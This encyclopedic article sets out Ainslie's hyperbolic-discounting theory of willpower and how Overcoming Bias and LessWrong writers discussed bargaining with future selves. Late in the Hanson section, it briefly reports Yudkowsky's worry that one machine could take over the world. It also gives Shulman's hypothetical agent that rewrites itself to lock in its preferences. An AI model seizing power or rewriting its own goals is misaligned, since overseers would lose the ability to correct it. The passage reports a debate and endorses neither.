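# George Ainslie's theory of willpower and its reception on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

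## Ainslie's theory: willpower as bargaining with one's future selves

George Ainslie is an American psychiatrist who developed a theory of willpower from experiments on how animals and people choose between rewards at different delays. He argues that a reward's value rises steeply as it gets closer, so the same person wants different things at different times. In his theory, people exercise willpower by bargaining with their future selves, based on the choices they expect those selves to make. The theory bears on what philosophers call akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment. Putting off work that one wants done is an everyday example. Economists, philosophers and addiction researchers have argued over the theory for decades. Some writers on the related websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong later took it up, while others there reached similar ideas independently.

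Ainslie began this research while training at Harvard Medical School and continued it at a veterans' hospital in Coatesville, Pennsylvania. His book *Breakdown of Will* (2001) started as a summary of a longer work, *Picoeconomics* (1992), and tries to explain why people keep doing things they expect to regret. In a review of *Breakdown of Will*, the philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures (2002) illustrates the puzzle with the novelist John Cheever, whose journals describe waking at three in the morning disgusted by drink and reaching for the whiskey bottle at noon.

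Standard economic theory has trouble explaining Cheever's behavior. It can treat a drinker as misinformed, or as someone for whom the drink is worth the hangover. But Ainslie (1999) points out in *The Dangers of Willpower* that neither kind of drinker would have any reason to buy disulfiram, a drug that people take so that alcohol will make them ill.

### Why preferences reverse

To discount a reward is to value it less because it lies in the future. Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting removes the same proportion of the value:

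V = A × δ^D

A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, and δ is the fraction of value that survives one day's wait. Ainslie argues that people and animals instead discount hyperbolically, valuing a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here k measures impatience. The curve falls very fast over the first few days and then flattens out.

With k = 0.2 per day (steep, but it keeps the numbers round), a reward of 100 in five days is worth 100/(1 + 0.2 × 5), or 50, today, so someone offered 60 now would take the 60. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward is worth 60/3 = 20 and the larger one 100/4 = 25, so the same person prefers the larger one, though only the delays are different. They sincerely plan to wait, and the plan holds until two and a half days before the smaller reward is due, when both are worth 40. After that they prefer the smaller reward, a switch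 known as a preference reversal.

An exponential discounter never reverses its preference this way. Let δ be about 0.87, so that 100 in five days again counts for 50. Ten days earlier, both values are smaller by the same factor. The 60 counts for 15 and the 100 for 12.5, so the discounter still prefers the 60. The shared delay cancels out of the comparison for any δ. A more patient exponential discounter would prefer the 100 at every distance.

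Ainslie demonstrates the reversal with a classroom exercise, which Scott-Kakures quotes from the book. He asks people to choose between a cheque for $100 now and one for $200 that they cannot cash for three years, and more than half usually take the $100. When he adds six years to both dates, almost everyone picks the $200. The money is hypothetical and people answer by a show of hands, so the exercise illustrates the effect more than it measures it.

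The animal work is better evidence in one respect, since pigeons do not respond to cultural norms or to hints from the experimenter. Ainslie describes pigeons that strongly tended to take a poorer, earlier portion of food. With experience, many learned to take a longer or more laborious route that kept the early food out of reach, which would gain them nothing if their preferences were steady.

Adults' choices about money are harder to reconcile with hyperbolic discounting. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) acknowledges that when investigators fitted discount curves to individual adults, about half were closer to exponential than hyperbolic. He presumes that these people discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate. That may well be right, but it means that adult behaviour alone cannot show whether people's underlying discounting is hyperbolic. Some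 writers on LessWrong doubt that people discount hyperbolically at all.

The economist David Laibson proposed a rival curve, which combines exponential discounting with a jump in value for whatever is available immediately. This curve also produces preference reversals. Other economists attributed the jump to aroused appetite or emotion. Ainslie objects that much impulsiveness involves no arousal, including simple procrastination and impatience about money that is still months away.

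### Interests, not inner persons

Ainslie calls the parties to such conflicts interests. An interest is the set of behaviours that a particular kind of reward has selected and maintains in a person. The word comes from politics, as in "the petroleum interest", and does not imply little people in the head. Someone who likes both chocolate and vanilla ice cream does not have separate interests for each, because while she wants chocolate she gains nothing by guarding against a later switch to vanilla. She may well have an ice cream interest and a diet interest, since she gets the benefit of a week's dieting only if she keeps herself from eating ice cream, and gets the ice cream only if she finds a way round the diet.

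Ainslie's theory treats interests as separate only when they are based on incompatible rewards that dominate at different times. All interests compete on the same measure, which is expected reward discounted to the present. The "selves" who bargain are the same person at successive times, not permanent parts of the mind as in some other models.

### From a bundle to a personal rule

Suppose the choice between 60 and 100 comes up every ten days, four times in all. Ainslie calls settling the whole series at once "bundling". The table gives the value of four plans, seen from the moment the first 60 is available.

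| Plan | 1st choice | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take 60 now, wait for 100 every later time | 60 | 25 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 114.2 |
| Wait for 100 every time | 50 | 25 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 104.2 |
| Take 60 every time | 60 | 20 | 12 | 8.6 | 100.6 |
| Wait now, take 60 every later time | 50 | 20 | 12 | 8.6 | 90.6 |

If the only options are to wait every time or to give in every time, waiting wins by about 104 to 101, even though the first 60 is available immediately. Each later pair favours waiting by a few points, and hyperbolic value falls slowly enough at long delays for those points to matter. (With only three choices, giving in would still win narrowly, by 92 to 91.7.) For the exponential discounter with δ at 0.87, waiting is worth about 66 and giving in about 80. Every pair favours the 60 by the same ratio, six to five, and so does any sum of them, so bundling cannot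 reverse the choice.

*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie 2012) reviews experiments that partly support this arithmetic. The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello used an auction to find the smallest early sum of money that each student strictly preferred to a larger later one. They then offered that choice five times, several days apart. Some students chose separately each time, while others had to make all five choices at the first session. A much larger proportion took the later rewards when they made all five choices together, and the same was true with slices of pizza instead of money. Ainslie and John Monterosso ran a similar experiment on rats, using amounts of sugar water close to the point of indifference. The rats waited for the larger amount more often when one choice determined the next three trials.

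The rat results rule out good manners or financial education as the explanation, but they don't quite show that the discount curve must be a hyperbola. Ainslie grants that Laibson's curve can also produce a bundling effect if the person's long-run discount rate is already low. He objects that this patience is what needs explaining.

Bundling alone does not give anyone willpower, because outside the laboratory nobody forces people to make the choices together. In the table, the best plan, at 114, is to take the 60 today and resist temptation from then on. But the same person will find the same plan best tomorrow, and again the day after. Thinking of today's lapse as one of a series may even encourage it, if the later occasions look like chances to make up for it.

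On Ainslie's account, self-prediction closes the loophole. People are unsure what they will do later, and they judge it partly by what they see themselves do now. A dieter who eats the chocolate today therefore learns something about whether she will keep to her diet. If she expects to repeat today's choice, the plan worth 114 is no longer available, and she is choosing between 104 and 101. Her present choice has become a test case for later ones. A personal rule is a resolution that someone keeps because breaking it once would predict breaking it again.

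In the example, waiting today is worth 10 less than lapsing, while three later waits are worth about 13.6 more than three later lapses. If the later choices all go the same way, waiting today is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of later success by some 74 percentage points, which is a large effect to expect from one choice. With ten choices in the series, the later difference rises to about 28, and an increase of about 35 points is enough. Rules should therefore work best when a person expects many similar future choices to depend on the current one.

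They should also stop working when the future is fixed. Ainslie illustrates this with a thought experiment of Monterosso's, in which a smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now, abstaining looks pointless. If the angel instead tells her that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette looks harmless. She has a reason to refuse only while her future smoking is in doubt. Ainslie draws the same conclusion from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already filled two boxes based on a forecast of what the chooser will take.

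The four totals in the table are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Today's self does best by lapsing while the later selves hold firm (114), second best if they all hold firm (104), third best if they all lapse (101), and worst by holding firm while the later selves lapse (91). When two people play such a game repeatedly, fear of retaliation can keep them cooperating. Ainslie calls the strategic interaction among a person's present and expected future choices "intertemporal bargaining" and identifies it with the will.

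The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that this isn't a true prisoner's dilemma, because nobody is motivated to take revenge on a past self. Ainslie agrees about revenge but denies that it matters. A past lapse is evidence that later selves won't cooperate either, so there is less reason to cooperate now, which has the same effect as a threat. Scott-Kakures still sees a problem, because someone who reasons "I abstained yesterday, so I'll abstain today" seems to be predicting her own behaviour when she ought to be deciding what to do. Ainslie's reply to Bratman explains why a lapse harms someone who already relies on the rule, but it is less clear how the first few successes come to count as a reason to abstain again.

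### Bright lines and precommitment

A rule's wording matters because it determines what counts as breaking the rule. People can renegotiate at the moment of temptation, say by allowing a cigarette on a birthday, as long as they can tell the exception from an excuse that would come up too often. A bright line is a boundary that stands out from any alternative, such as the line between some heroin and none. Dieters have no such line, since they must eat something. According to figures Ainslie cites, most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit for good, while five per cent of overweight dieters keep the weight off. These figures are at best suggestive evidence that bright lines help, since they come from separate studies and eating differs from smoking in other ways.

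Precommitment, unlike a personal rule, means removing or penalising a future option in advance so that a later self cannot easily choose it. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and a spendthrift can leave his wallet at home. The pigeons that took the long way round were also precommitting. A personal rule leaves the option available. A smoker with a rule against smoking can still reach for a cigarette, and the only penalty is the damage to her expectations about her own future behaviour. Ainslie found that pigeons which had learned some resistance to temptation still did not treat their choices as precedents, so personal rules may need a human sort of self-awareness.

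There is little direct evidence that people treat their choices as precedents. Kirby and Guastello had a third group of students who chose freely each time but were told beforehand that the present choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. These students waited more often than those who were told nothing, but less often than those who had to make all five choices at once. Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues repeated the money experiment with students, half of whom smoked, using four choices two weeks apart. The smokers became more patient both when they heard the same suggestion and when they had to choose for the whole series.

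In 2021 Ainslie wrote that such results "have not been dramatic", which he connects with the short series and small rewards. In a later, less encouraging experiment, two hundred adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart, after forecasting how much they would do. They showed little awareness that their first performance could help predict their second. Ainslie answers that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their forecasts as resolutions.

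Ainslie relies more on evidence from relapse. Drinkers, dieters and smokers who slip after a period of success often report a sudden collapse of confidence, and in one experiment people felt craving when they believed they had drunk alcohol, whether or not the drink contained any. This fits a theory of self-prediction well, but it also fits other theories of discouragement. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie admits that his hypothesis has gone beyond documented fact and that people experience themselves as basically unitary.

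### What rules cost

Ainslie recommends rules with reservations, because the mechanism that gives a single choice so much weight also does harm. His 1999 essay is mostly about how this happens.

A person who treats every choice as a precedent starts to choose legalistically. She considers what precedent eating a piece of cake would set, rather than whether that piece is worth eating. If she is unsure how she will later judge today's choice, she may be stricter than her own long-term good requires.

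Lapses also do more damage than they otherwise would. After a failure, the easy way for a person to save her general confidence in her will is to blame the circumstances. She decides that she can't resist smoking after meals, or can't keep her temper with incompetent clerks, and then stops trying in those circumstances. Ainslie calls such an area a lapse district, after the vice districts that Victorian cities tolerated because they lacked the political will to suppress them. A drinking binge can work the same way. The alcoholic's rule holds until the first drink, which marks the start of a period in which the rule does not apply. Without a boundary to contain it, a failure can spread, because each broken resolution makes the next one less believable.

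Rules also give people a motive to overlook their own lapses. A dieter who wants to go on eating and to stay confident in the diet has two reasons not to notice an extra helping. Ainslie thinks this is how people who believe they "eat like a bird" gain weight.

A drawback of personal rules is that they may not serve a person's longest-range interests. Rules work best when they govern things that can be counted, such as calories, money or hours worked. "Eat what you will be glad of in retrospect" would be a better rule than a strict diet if anyone could enforce it. A middle-range interest with clear criteria can therefore win out over both momentary impulses and richer but vaguer long-range goals, and the result can be a compulsion. Ainslie's examples include anorexia and miserliness, and he expects such compulsions especially in people who adopted strict rules to end an earlier excess. Much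 of this is clinical interpretation. The theory is attractive because it explains both too little and too much self-control with one mechanism, whereas if willpower were simply strength, more of it would always be better.

### Resolve, suppression and the critics

For most of his career Ainslie used "willpower" to mean only keeping personal rules. His 2021 article, published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with replies from other researchers, divides willpower into resolve and suppression. Resolve is the old mechanism, in which a person treats the present choice as a test case. Suppression means keeping one's attention off the temptation, or damping the appetite for it, while carrying out an intention already formed. Ainslie compares the two to ways of saving an unpopular measure in a legislature. Resolve is like attaching the measure to a bigger, more popular bill, and suppression is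 like holding the floor and refusing to recognise opponents.

Suppression is tiring and cannot last. Ainslie thinks most laboratory studies of willpower, such as those using marshmallows or monotonous button-pressing, are studies of suppression. Resolve can be almost effortless once a person is sure of it. Orthodox Jewish smokers who never smoke on the Sabbath report no urge to smoke that day, but strong urges on other days. Resolve becomes hard work when a person has a plausible excuse to give in and has to argue with themselves about it.

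The philosopher and economist Don Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, likes this account of resolve but rejects its foundation, Ainslie's claim that the hyperbola is an inborn way of valuing delay. He argues that animals in the wild rarely face options that differ only in when they get to eat. A bee that feeds at a nearby patch and ignores a richer one over the hill may do so because she sees no wasp at the first and cannot tell whether there is one at the second. Her choices would look like hyperbolic discounting to an observer who assumed that the patches differed only in delay. This is a serious objection to Ainslie's claim about the hyperbola, but a weaker one to his theory of rules. If people's preferences do reverse as rewards come near, for whatever reason, they still have a problem with their later selves, and treating choices as precedents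 might still help.

In another reply, the psychologists Fritz Strack, Roland Deutsch and Bleen Abraham attribute temptation to the interplay of two systems, one impulsive and associative, the other reflective and easily disrupted by distraction or exhaustion. They mention alcoholic patients for whom stronger resolutions were not enough. These patients' treatment improved when therapists retrained their automatic tendency to reach for a drink, a result that Ainslie's bargaining model does not obviously predict.

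Other psychologists doubt that willpower matters much. People who score high on self-control report fewer troublesome desires and consciously use self-control less often than others do. They seem to rely on good habits, goals they actually want, and avoiding temptation. Ainslie accepts the finding about desires but disputes the conclusion. He says a good habit is usually an old bargain that no longer faces competing impulses. His evidence is that a few lapses without an excuse are enough to break a habit such as running, however many times the person has run before. This gives a way to test whether a habit is a rule or a mere routine, but it doesn't address the avoidance of temptation. Someone who keeps no whiskey in the house has precommitted, in Ainslie's own terms, and if that is how most successful people manage, intertemporal bargaining explains less of everyday self-control than he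 supposes.

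## Robin Hanson on precommitment and the divided mind

Binding one's later self was a recurring topic on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in 2006. Its masthead showed Ulysses and the Sirens. Hanson's posts on self-control and commitment do not cite Ainslie. He came to the subject through economics and, later, social psychology, so their points of agreement look like parallel work rather than influence.

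### Discounting and deals across time

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, then one of the blog's main contributors, published "Against Discount Rates" on 21 January 2008, according to a LessWrong rerun of the post (MinibearRex, 2011). Yudkowsky objected to caring less about something merely because it comes later, though he accepted discounting for interest or for the chance that a catastrophe strikes first. If each year of delay reduces an event's importance by 5%, sparing one person torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later. At the same rate, one person in 1600 would have counted for more than 1.2 billion people in 2008.

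Those figures come from exponential discounting. Yudkowsky thought any other curve was worse, because it would force people to "wage war" against their future selves. In his example, someone pays a dollar in 2008 to get option A in 2011 rather than B in 2010, then pays another dollar in 2009 to switch back to B. Ainslie's hyperbola can produce this reversal. Suppose k is 1 per year, and A is worth 100 when it arrives and B 70. In 2008 A is worth 25 and B about 23, but in 2009 A is worth about 33 and B 35.

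Hanson replied in the comments that people at different times really do want different things, and that they should try to make deals. We could agree to invest for our descendants, for example, and they could agree to remember and revere us. Hanson proposes deals as the answer to many conflicts, a view his friend Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2015), calls "dealism". Caplan complains that the deals Hanson proposes consistently fail the market test. Unlike a personal rule of Ainslie's kind, this deal also needs the agreement of our descendants, who can't give it, and we won't be there to collect what they owe us.

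One commenter asked, in effect, what happens if the earlier party can impose its preferences on the later one. He imagined an agent that, counting from the present, gives full weight to benefits within the next year, half weight to those between one and a hundred years away, and none to anything later. Its priorities therefore shift as time passes. If it could rewrite itself, it would want its preferences to count from the date of the rewrite instead of from the present. An agent that did this in 2008 would, from 2108 on, value nothing in its future. Hanson addressed his reply to "Carl", so the commenter was almost certainly Carl Shulman, whose conversation with Yudkowsky had prompted the post. Hanson conceded that agents who care little about the future can greatly damage it if they have the power.

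The example also shows that Yudkowsky's claim about curves was too broad. As the economist Eric Rasmusen argued two months later in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting* (2008), the inconsistency comes from measuring time from a moving present, not from the shape of the curve. Shulman's agent keeps its odd three-step curve but becomes consistent by measuring time from a fixed date, which means the preferences of its later selves no longer count.

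Another commenter thought "war" was the wrong word, since two people with different preferences don't have to fight. Under ordinary game theory, the 2008 self should foresee that the 2009 self will reverse the choice, and so keep the first dollar. That saves money, but the 2008 self still ends up with B, the option it likes less. To get A, it has to bargain with the later self or find a way to bind it.

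### Why bind someone who will know more?

Binding had come up on the blog more than a year earlier. In *Future Selves*, from December 2006, the contributor Hal Finney described compulsive gamblers who put themselves on a list to be kept out of casinos. He recalled that Hanson had, some years before, pointed to a paper by the economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, who wanted institutions to end the "dictatorship of the present" and give future selves more say. This is one documented way Hanson encountered the idea of successive selves. Finney himself found it confusing to treat his future self as a different person. A reader warned that people often save too much out of respect for thrift, and that a binding savings plan could make this mistake hard to undo for an elderly person who would be better off spending.

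Hanson's own puzzle, in *Future Self Paternalism*, was how two young men could reasonably expect their later selves to be so much more biased than they were. He wrote it before one of them, the philosopher Toby Ord, launched the charity pledge Giving What We Can in 2009. Ord had told Hanson that he wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least a tenth of their income to charity in poor countries. The other was the economist Robert Fogel, whom Hanson quotes on choosing after college between working as a left-wing activist and joining his father's meat-packing business. His father pointed out that the higher wage in the business would let him pay several activists in his place. Fogel saw the logic but refused, because he expected to give a little less each year until he gave nothing. Hanson was puzzled because people usually justify paternalism by the ignorance and irrationality of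 the person they restrain, while Fogel's and Ord's later selves would be just as rational and better informed.

Ord answered in the comments that he was "mainly hedging against preference change rather than belief change". He did not claim to have truer beliefs than his future self, but he thought his future self was more likely to have a less moral preference. He also corrected the figure, saying he meant to give away everything above £10,000 a year, adjusted for inflation. The pledge was not absolute, and in the terms used for Ainslie's theory it was precommitment by penalty. He would break it if he needed a year's salary to stay alive, but if he broke it for a poor reason he would feel bad and others would think less of him.

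Hanson pressed Ord on whether his younger self might be the biased one. He suggested that young men are prone to overconfidence and the pursuit of glory, and that the young Ord would be celebrated for his devotion while the older Ord paid for it. Ord granted that he surely had biases but saw no evidence that these were affecting him, and said that refusing to decide until every bias was gone would be worse. Hanson asked whether Ord was dismissing the possibility just because he did not feel biased.

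Ord's reply seems to answer the puzzle as Hanson first put it, since a well-informed person can still want the wrong things, but it does not settle whose preference should win. Ainslie's drinker is an easier case, because he regrets the whiskey both before and after he drinks it and wants it only at the time. Fogel feared a change that might never reverse, in which case he would never regret it, and steep discounting doesn't explain such a change. Ord's own case lies somewhere between. He doubted that he would ever come to think a nicer dinner mattered more than curing someone's blindness, but worried that he would have trouble doing what he still believed was right. That would be akrasia, whereas simply ceasing to care about the poor would not.

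### The argument against paternalism

In *Bias on Self-Control Bias* (2007), Hanson considered whether other people should bind us. He starts from the premise that someone who knows her self-control is weak, and can commit herself in advance, gains nothing from a paternalist, because she can buy the small tub of ice cream herself. So, he says, anyone who defends paternalism on grounds of self-control has to assume that we underestimate our weakness. Hanson asks why, if we do, it isn't enough to tell us, and why we wouldn't believe the advice. He suspects a further bias toward assuming that others have too little self-control. An ethics paper by Tyler Cowen had convinced him that people also commonly overestimate their own self-control problems, but he found no papers in the large economics literature on self-control that considered this possibility.

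He supports the first premise with two economics papers. In one, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier modelled how firms such as gyms and credit card companies design contracts, and concluded that inconsistent preferences harm only consumers who are naive about them. In the other, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin found that self-control problems plausibly cause severely harmful addictions only when people are partly unaware of those problems. But O'Donoghue and Rabin also found that awareness can make over-consumption worse in some environments, so their paper supports Hanson less than it seems to.

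A reader objected that the word "we" was too broad, since paternalism needs only some people to underestimate their weakness. It may then burden everyone else, as would a law making everybody carry an umbrella because a few people can't judge the weather. Hanson also agreed with another commenter that markets might supply too few ways to commit even if nobody underestimated their weakness, and that regulation could then encourage more.

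Later evidence mostly favours the assumption that Hanson doubted. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2016) surveyed students about when they would hand in an assignment, and found that they were systematically overconfident about themselves but significantly more accurate about their classmates. This is evidence against the idea that we exaggerate other people's weakness, at least for students with deadlines. The LessWrong post *Restraint Bias* describes how smokers trying to quit who think themselves immune to temptation enter tempting situations more readily and are more likely to relapse. However, in 2014 Hanson added a note about a 2011 theoretical paper, which found that people who fail to learn how much self-control they have end up underestimating it.

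Private institutions may offer another alternative to a law, besides telling people about their weakness. Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, points out that people can choose organisations whose members have done well in the past, without understanding why. Someone who has no idea that he is impulsive might join an employer whose rules happen to restrain him. Such rules could partly replace a paternalist law for naive people as well as for those who knowingly seek commitment.

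Rasmusen (2012) argues more directly against the step from self-knowledge to freedom. He models one person as three selves at different times who cannot borrow against future income. Suppressing a vice hurts the present self and helps a later one. If the later self can also transfer income to the present one, every self can be better off, even if the person discounts exponentially and so never reverses a preference. This arrangement resembles Hanson's deal across time, with an outsider enforcing it. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the selves cannot borrow, and on whether one accepts three moments of a life as parties whose gains and losses can be weighed separately.

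### Near and far modes

By January 2009 Hanson had a different account of why people fail to do what they say they want. *A Tale Of Two Tradeoffs* begins with two design problems for a social mind. The first is that its thoughts must both guide decisions and make a good impression on others, since keeping a separate mind for each job would take a lot of resources. The second is that detailed thinking also takes a lot of resources, so the mind must think about some things only in outline. Detail is most useful for things that are close, real and likely, while an outline is enough for those that are distant or hypothetical.

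Hanson's main claim is that these two tradeoffs line up. Others learn a lot about a person's values from what she says about the distant future, though saying it has few immediate consequences, while what she does this afternoon does have consequences. So a simple rule is to use abstract, "far" thinking mainly to maintain a good image and detailed, "near" thinking mainly to make good decisions. The rule also makes hypocrisy manageable, since it would otherwise be very hard to keep two coherent sets of opinions that differ only where others can't see. Hanson uses it to explain why people say they want to lose weight but don't eat less, and why they profess concern for distant generations but save nothing for them. He says that perhaps neither kind of thinking is the true one.

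The near/far distinction comes from construal-level theory, a psychological theory of how distance changes the features people attend to. The LessWrong post *If epistemic and instrumental rationality strongly conflict* calls Hanson one of the theory's most prolific advocates and says he gives it "an unusual twist".

Hanson's account and Ainslie's overlap most directly on dieting, which one reader thought was Hanson's weakest example. Dieters know that their short-term and long-term desires conflict, and they talk about it constantly, whereas the hypocrisy Hanson describes works only if people don't notice it. The benefits of a diet also go mostly to the dieter. Ainslie's pigeons are a further difficulty, because they too choose the larger reward when both are far off and the smaller one when it is near, yet they have no reputation to protect. Concern for image may still explain some of the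 gap between human ideals and conduct. In *Toward Honest Ideals*, from about May 2009, Hanson quotes an experiment in which thoughts of finding a mate made women more helpful in public but not in private. The experiment shows that people adjust their conduct to an audience, but not that a separate mode of thinking is responsible.

Chad, a commenter on the 2009 post, recommended *Breakdown of Will* as some of the most thought-provoking writing he had come across recently. He also told Hanson that treating every failure of willpower as a clash between decisions and image was an overgeneralisation. Hanson replied that willpower "makes no sense without a conflict between different internal systems". Ainslie tries to show that willpower can make sense without separate systems, since the interests in his theory all compete within a single process of valuation. Hanson's reply does not address that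 possibility, which is further reason to think he was working independently of Ainslie.

### Should ideals bind conduct?

If people are divided in this way, one response is to side with the ideals. Manon, a commenter on *Toward Honest Ideals*, described the near mind as a selfish ape that controls our bodies, and wanted to keep its skill at prediction but destroy its power to choose. Hanson answered that "we would do well to resolve our internal conflicts" instead of carrying on a civil war, and he disputed that "good" simply means far ideals. Another reader asked by whose standard we would do well, and joked that of course the near rebels wanted a ceasefire just when they were about to be crushed. The question is fair, because Hanson can't recommend a settlement from a position outside both modes.

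Hanson made his fullest case against precommitment in *Beware Commitment*, written after Yudkowsky had left the blog in 2009. It opens with an experiment on policies and personal plans that people felt they should support more than they wanted to, such as a petrol-price measure or exercising. Half the participants were told that a programme would start as soon as possible, and half that it would start in the distant future, for instance in two years. Those told of the distant start supported it more. The researchers suggested that policymakers could win backing for worthy measures by stressing a distant start. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2007), reviewing work on conflicts between what people want to do and what they feel they should do, likewise looked for ways to help people choose far-sighted options. One of Hanson's readers pointed out a more ordinary explanation for the petrol result,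 that two years' notice gives people time to buy a more efficient car or move closer to work.

Hanson's conclusion is nearly the opposite of the psychologists'. He speculates that our forager ancestors could safely hold lofty ideals because they had few ways to make each other keep promises. Farming societies enforced commitments better, but only a limited set of approved ones. Even now the law forbids many kinds of contract, and people rarely sign contracts that would penalise them for failing to lose weight. So we talk as if we want to follow our ideals, but we mostly arrange to make decisions through practical, near-mode thinking. Hanson regards this as a delicate balance between idealistic and practical thinking, and he fears that stronger commitment would let one side "win big over the other".

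The evidence from contracts is weaker than he suggests. Someone who overestimates her self-control will also see no need for a contract, whichever mode she would prefer to obey. A commenter also argued that the choices we make when commitment is difficult are no better a guide to what we really want than the ones we would make if it were easy. In the same discussion, a man described planning to be at the gym three mornings a week. Under a watertight contract, he would have had to go even when exhausted after a late Sunday night, but he admitted that he would also have kept track of the time on Sunday.

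Hanson ended by applying the argument to artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky thought a single machine might suddenly become powerful enough to take over the world, and wanted to give it good values first. Hanson described this plan as endowing the machine with "an immutable summary of our best ideals", and called it an extreme case of hoping for a commitment strong enough to produce the world our far minds want. Shulman's self-rewriting agent would have locked in a preference for the short term, whereas Hanson worried about locking in the high-minded preferences people express when little is at stake for them.

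Michael Vassar, an associate of Yudkowsky's, objected that Yudkowsky knew the danger of giving a machine something like the Ten Commandments. Hanson added the objection to his post and partly accepted it. Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the machine do what we would collectively choose if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Hanson thought the last phrase reflected far-mode thinking, but conceded that the first nearly rules out mistakes by definition. He still worried that building the machine would mean settling many consequential details that the definition leaves open, and he expected the people settling them to think in far mode. He did not say which details, so it is hard to judge how much of the danger a careful design would remove.

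## Personal rules and bargains with future selves on LessWrong

Several writers on LessWrong, unlike Hanson, took the idea of bargaining with oneself directly from Ainslie. The site grew out of Overcoming Bias in early 2009, and that spring a member with the handle ciphergoth introduced *Breakdown of Will* to it in a short post, *Akrasia, hyperbolic discounting, and picoeconomics*. ("Picoeconomics" is Ainslie's name for the economics of conflict inside one person.)

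The post explains preference reversal with an evening spent on the site. A month ahead, ciphergoth would rather wake up rested than stay up all night reading comments, but when the evening comes, the preference reverses. The post compares this to knowing that on a certain date someone will force you to take a "murder pill", after which you will want only to kill as many people as possible. To prevent the killings, you might frame yourself for a crime so that you would be in prison when the pill took effect. An alcoholic who moves to a town where nobody sells alcohol is doing much the same thing. *What is PICOECONOMICS?*, on Ainslie's website, calls the result "limited warfare among successive selves".

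The comparison makes precommitment look reasonable, but it exaggerates the conflict, because the pill changes a person's values for good, whereas the tired reader regrets the late night by morning. When a commenter asked whether Ainslie's theory covers murder pills, ciphergoth answered that it covers only changes of mind that we can anticipate because of hyperbolic discounting.

The post also doesn't explain where a resolution gets its force, which is the centre of the theory. It mentions that resolutions help, that bright lines are easier to keep and that willpower has dangers, but it leaves out bundling and the idea that people treat today's choice as evidence about later ones. Peter McCluskey's July 2010 review of the book on his blog did report that intertemporal bargains produce rules that bundle rewards, and that these rules make behaviour look more like exponential discounting. He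 thought only small parts of the book would surprise someone who already knew a fair amount of psychology.

In the comments on the 2009 post, ciphergoth defined akrasia as acting against one's own long-term interests, and a commenter replied that this is imprudence. Someone who wholeheartedly endorses living for the moment is imprudent but not akratic, while someone who fails to do what she thinks morally right can be akratic without being imprudent. Ciphergoth conceded that Ainslie had perhaps turned the word to his own ends. Philosophers have made a related complaint. Scott-Kakures notes that hyperbolic discounting describes inconsistency over time, which will disappoint some theorists of akrasia, and Craig Hanson argues in *Hyperbolic Discounting, Selfhood and Irrationality* (2008) that Ainslie's model yields only a "deflated" version of akrasia. The difficulty is that a drinker whose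 preference has reversed wants the drink more when he takes it, whereas in strict akrasia he would still judge then that he ought not to.

In the other exchange, a reader described his "implicit moral contract" with himself as an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which any of his future selves could defect. Ciphergoth answered that Ainslie describes something more like a sequence of one-shot dilemmas, because the parties change over time and it may not make sense to think of them as existing continuously. But players have no reason to cooperate in an isolated one-shot dilemma, and in Ainslie's theory the games are linked by a person's predictions of their own future choices.

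### Oaths and fences

Scott Alexander, later known for the blog *Slate Star Codex*, tried the theory on himself in 2009. He had not read Ainslie's books and had found no specific advice in the articles, so he worked out his own. Until then, he had almost never opened a book after classes. He wrote down an oath to study for two hours a day and swore it aloud, calling on various fictional deities. The oath specified what counted as studying (watching television with a book in his lap did not), listed emergencies that would excuse him, and allowed him five days off a month for any reason. It expired after a month.

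He kept the oath exactly. The daily study, he reported, felt like a project with a deadline, where earlier resolutions had ended in apathy.

The exceptions follow from Ainslie's account of lapses. Alexander expected that something would eventually force him to miss a day, and an oath that allowed for this would remain credible afterward. The time limit should have weakened the oath, because it made the rule cover fewer choices. Alexander compensated by raising the stakes, telling himself that success would give him a great method of self-improvement and that failure would doom him to a life of laziness. Each evening's study therefore put all his future resolutions at stake, as well as that month's.

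P. J. Eby, a self-help coach and the forum's most persistent critic of Ainslie, thought the method worked because Alexander had decided beforehand what to do in each situation that might come up, which left less to settle by willpower at the time. He thought the oath and the ritual contributed little, and warned that staking one's whole future on an oath creates a disaster where none existed. Alexander's trial can't separate these explanations, since he changed everything at once.

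Alexander asked readers to announce their own oaths in advance, so that failures would be reported along with successes. One reader resolved to do three hours of mathematics every workday and failed on the second day. He later added that he had been suffering from undiagnosed bipolar disorder. Another had used the same method for years and found it very reliable for goals a few weeks or months away, but called it the nuclear option of willpower, to be used sparingly. A third said that any new method worked perfectly for him and his friends for a few days or months and then stopped working, a pattern that is consistent with a one-month success.

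Alexander returned to the subject in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), which links back to ciphergoth's post. In its thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that will make him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts because he could give the money to charity, and with 99% of his pacifism he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone. He then gets the same offer again. If every version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming up to five points more murderous than he currently is, the original Gandhi plans to take five pills and stop at 95%. But the 95% Gandhi makes the next decision, and he is comfortable with 90%. At 90% he is comfortable with 85%, and so on until he is rampaging through Delhi. The original Gandhi would have given up all the money to avoid this result.

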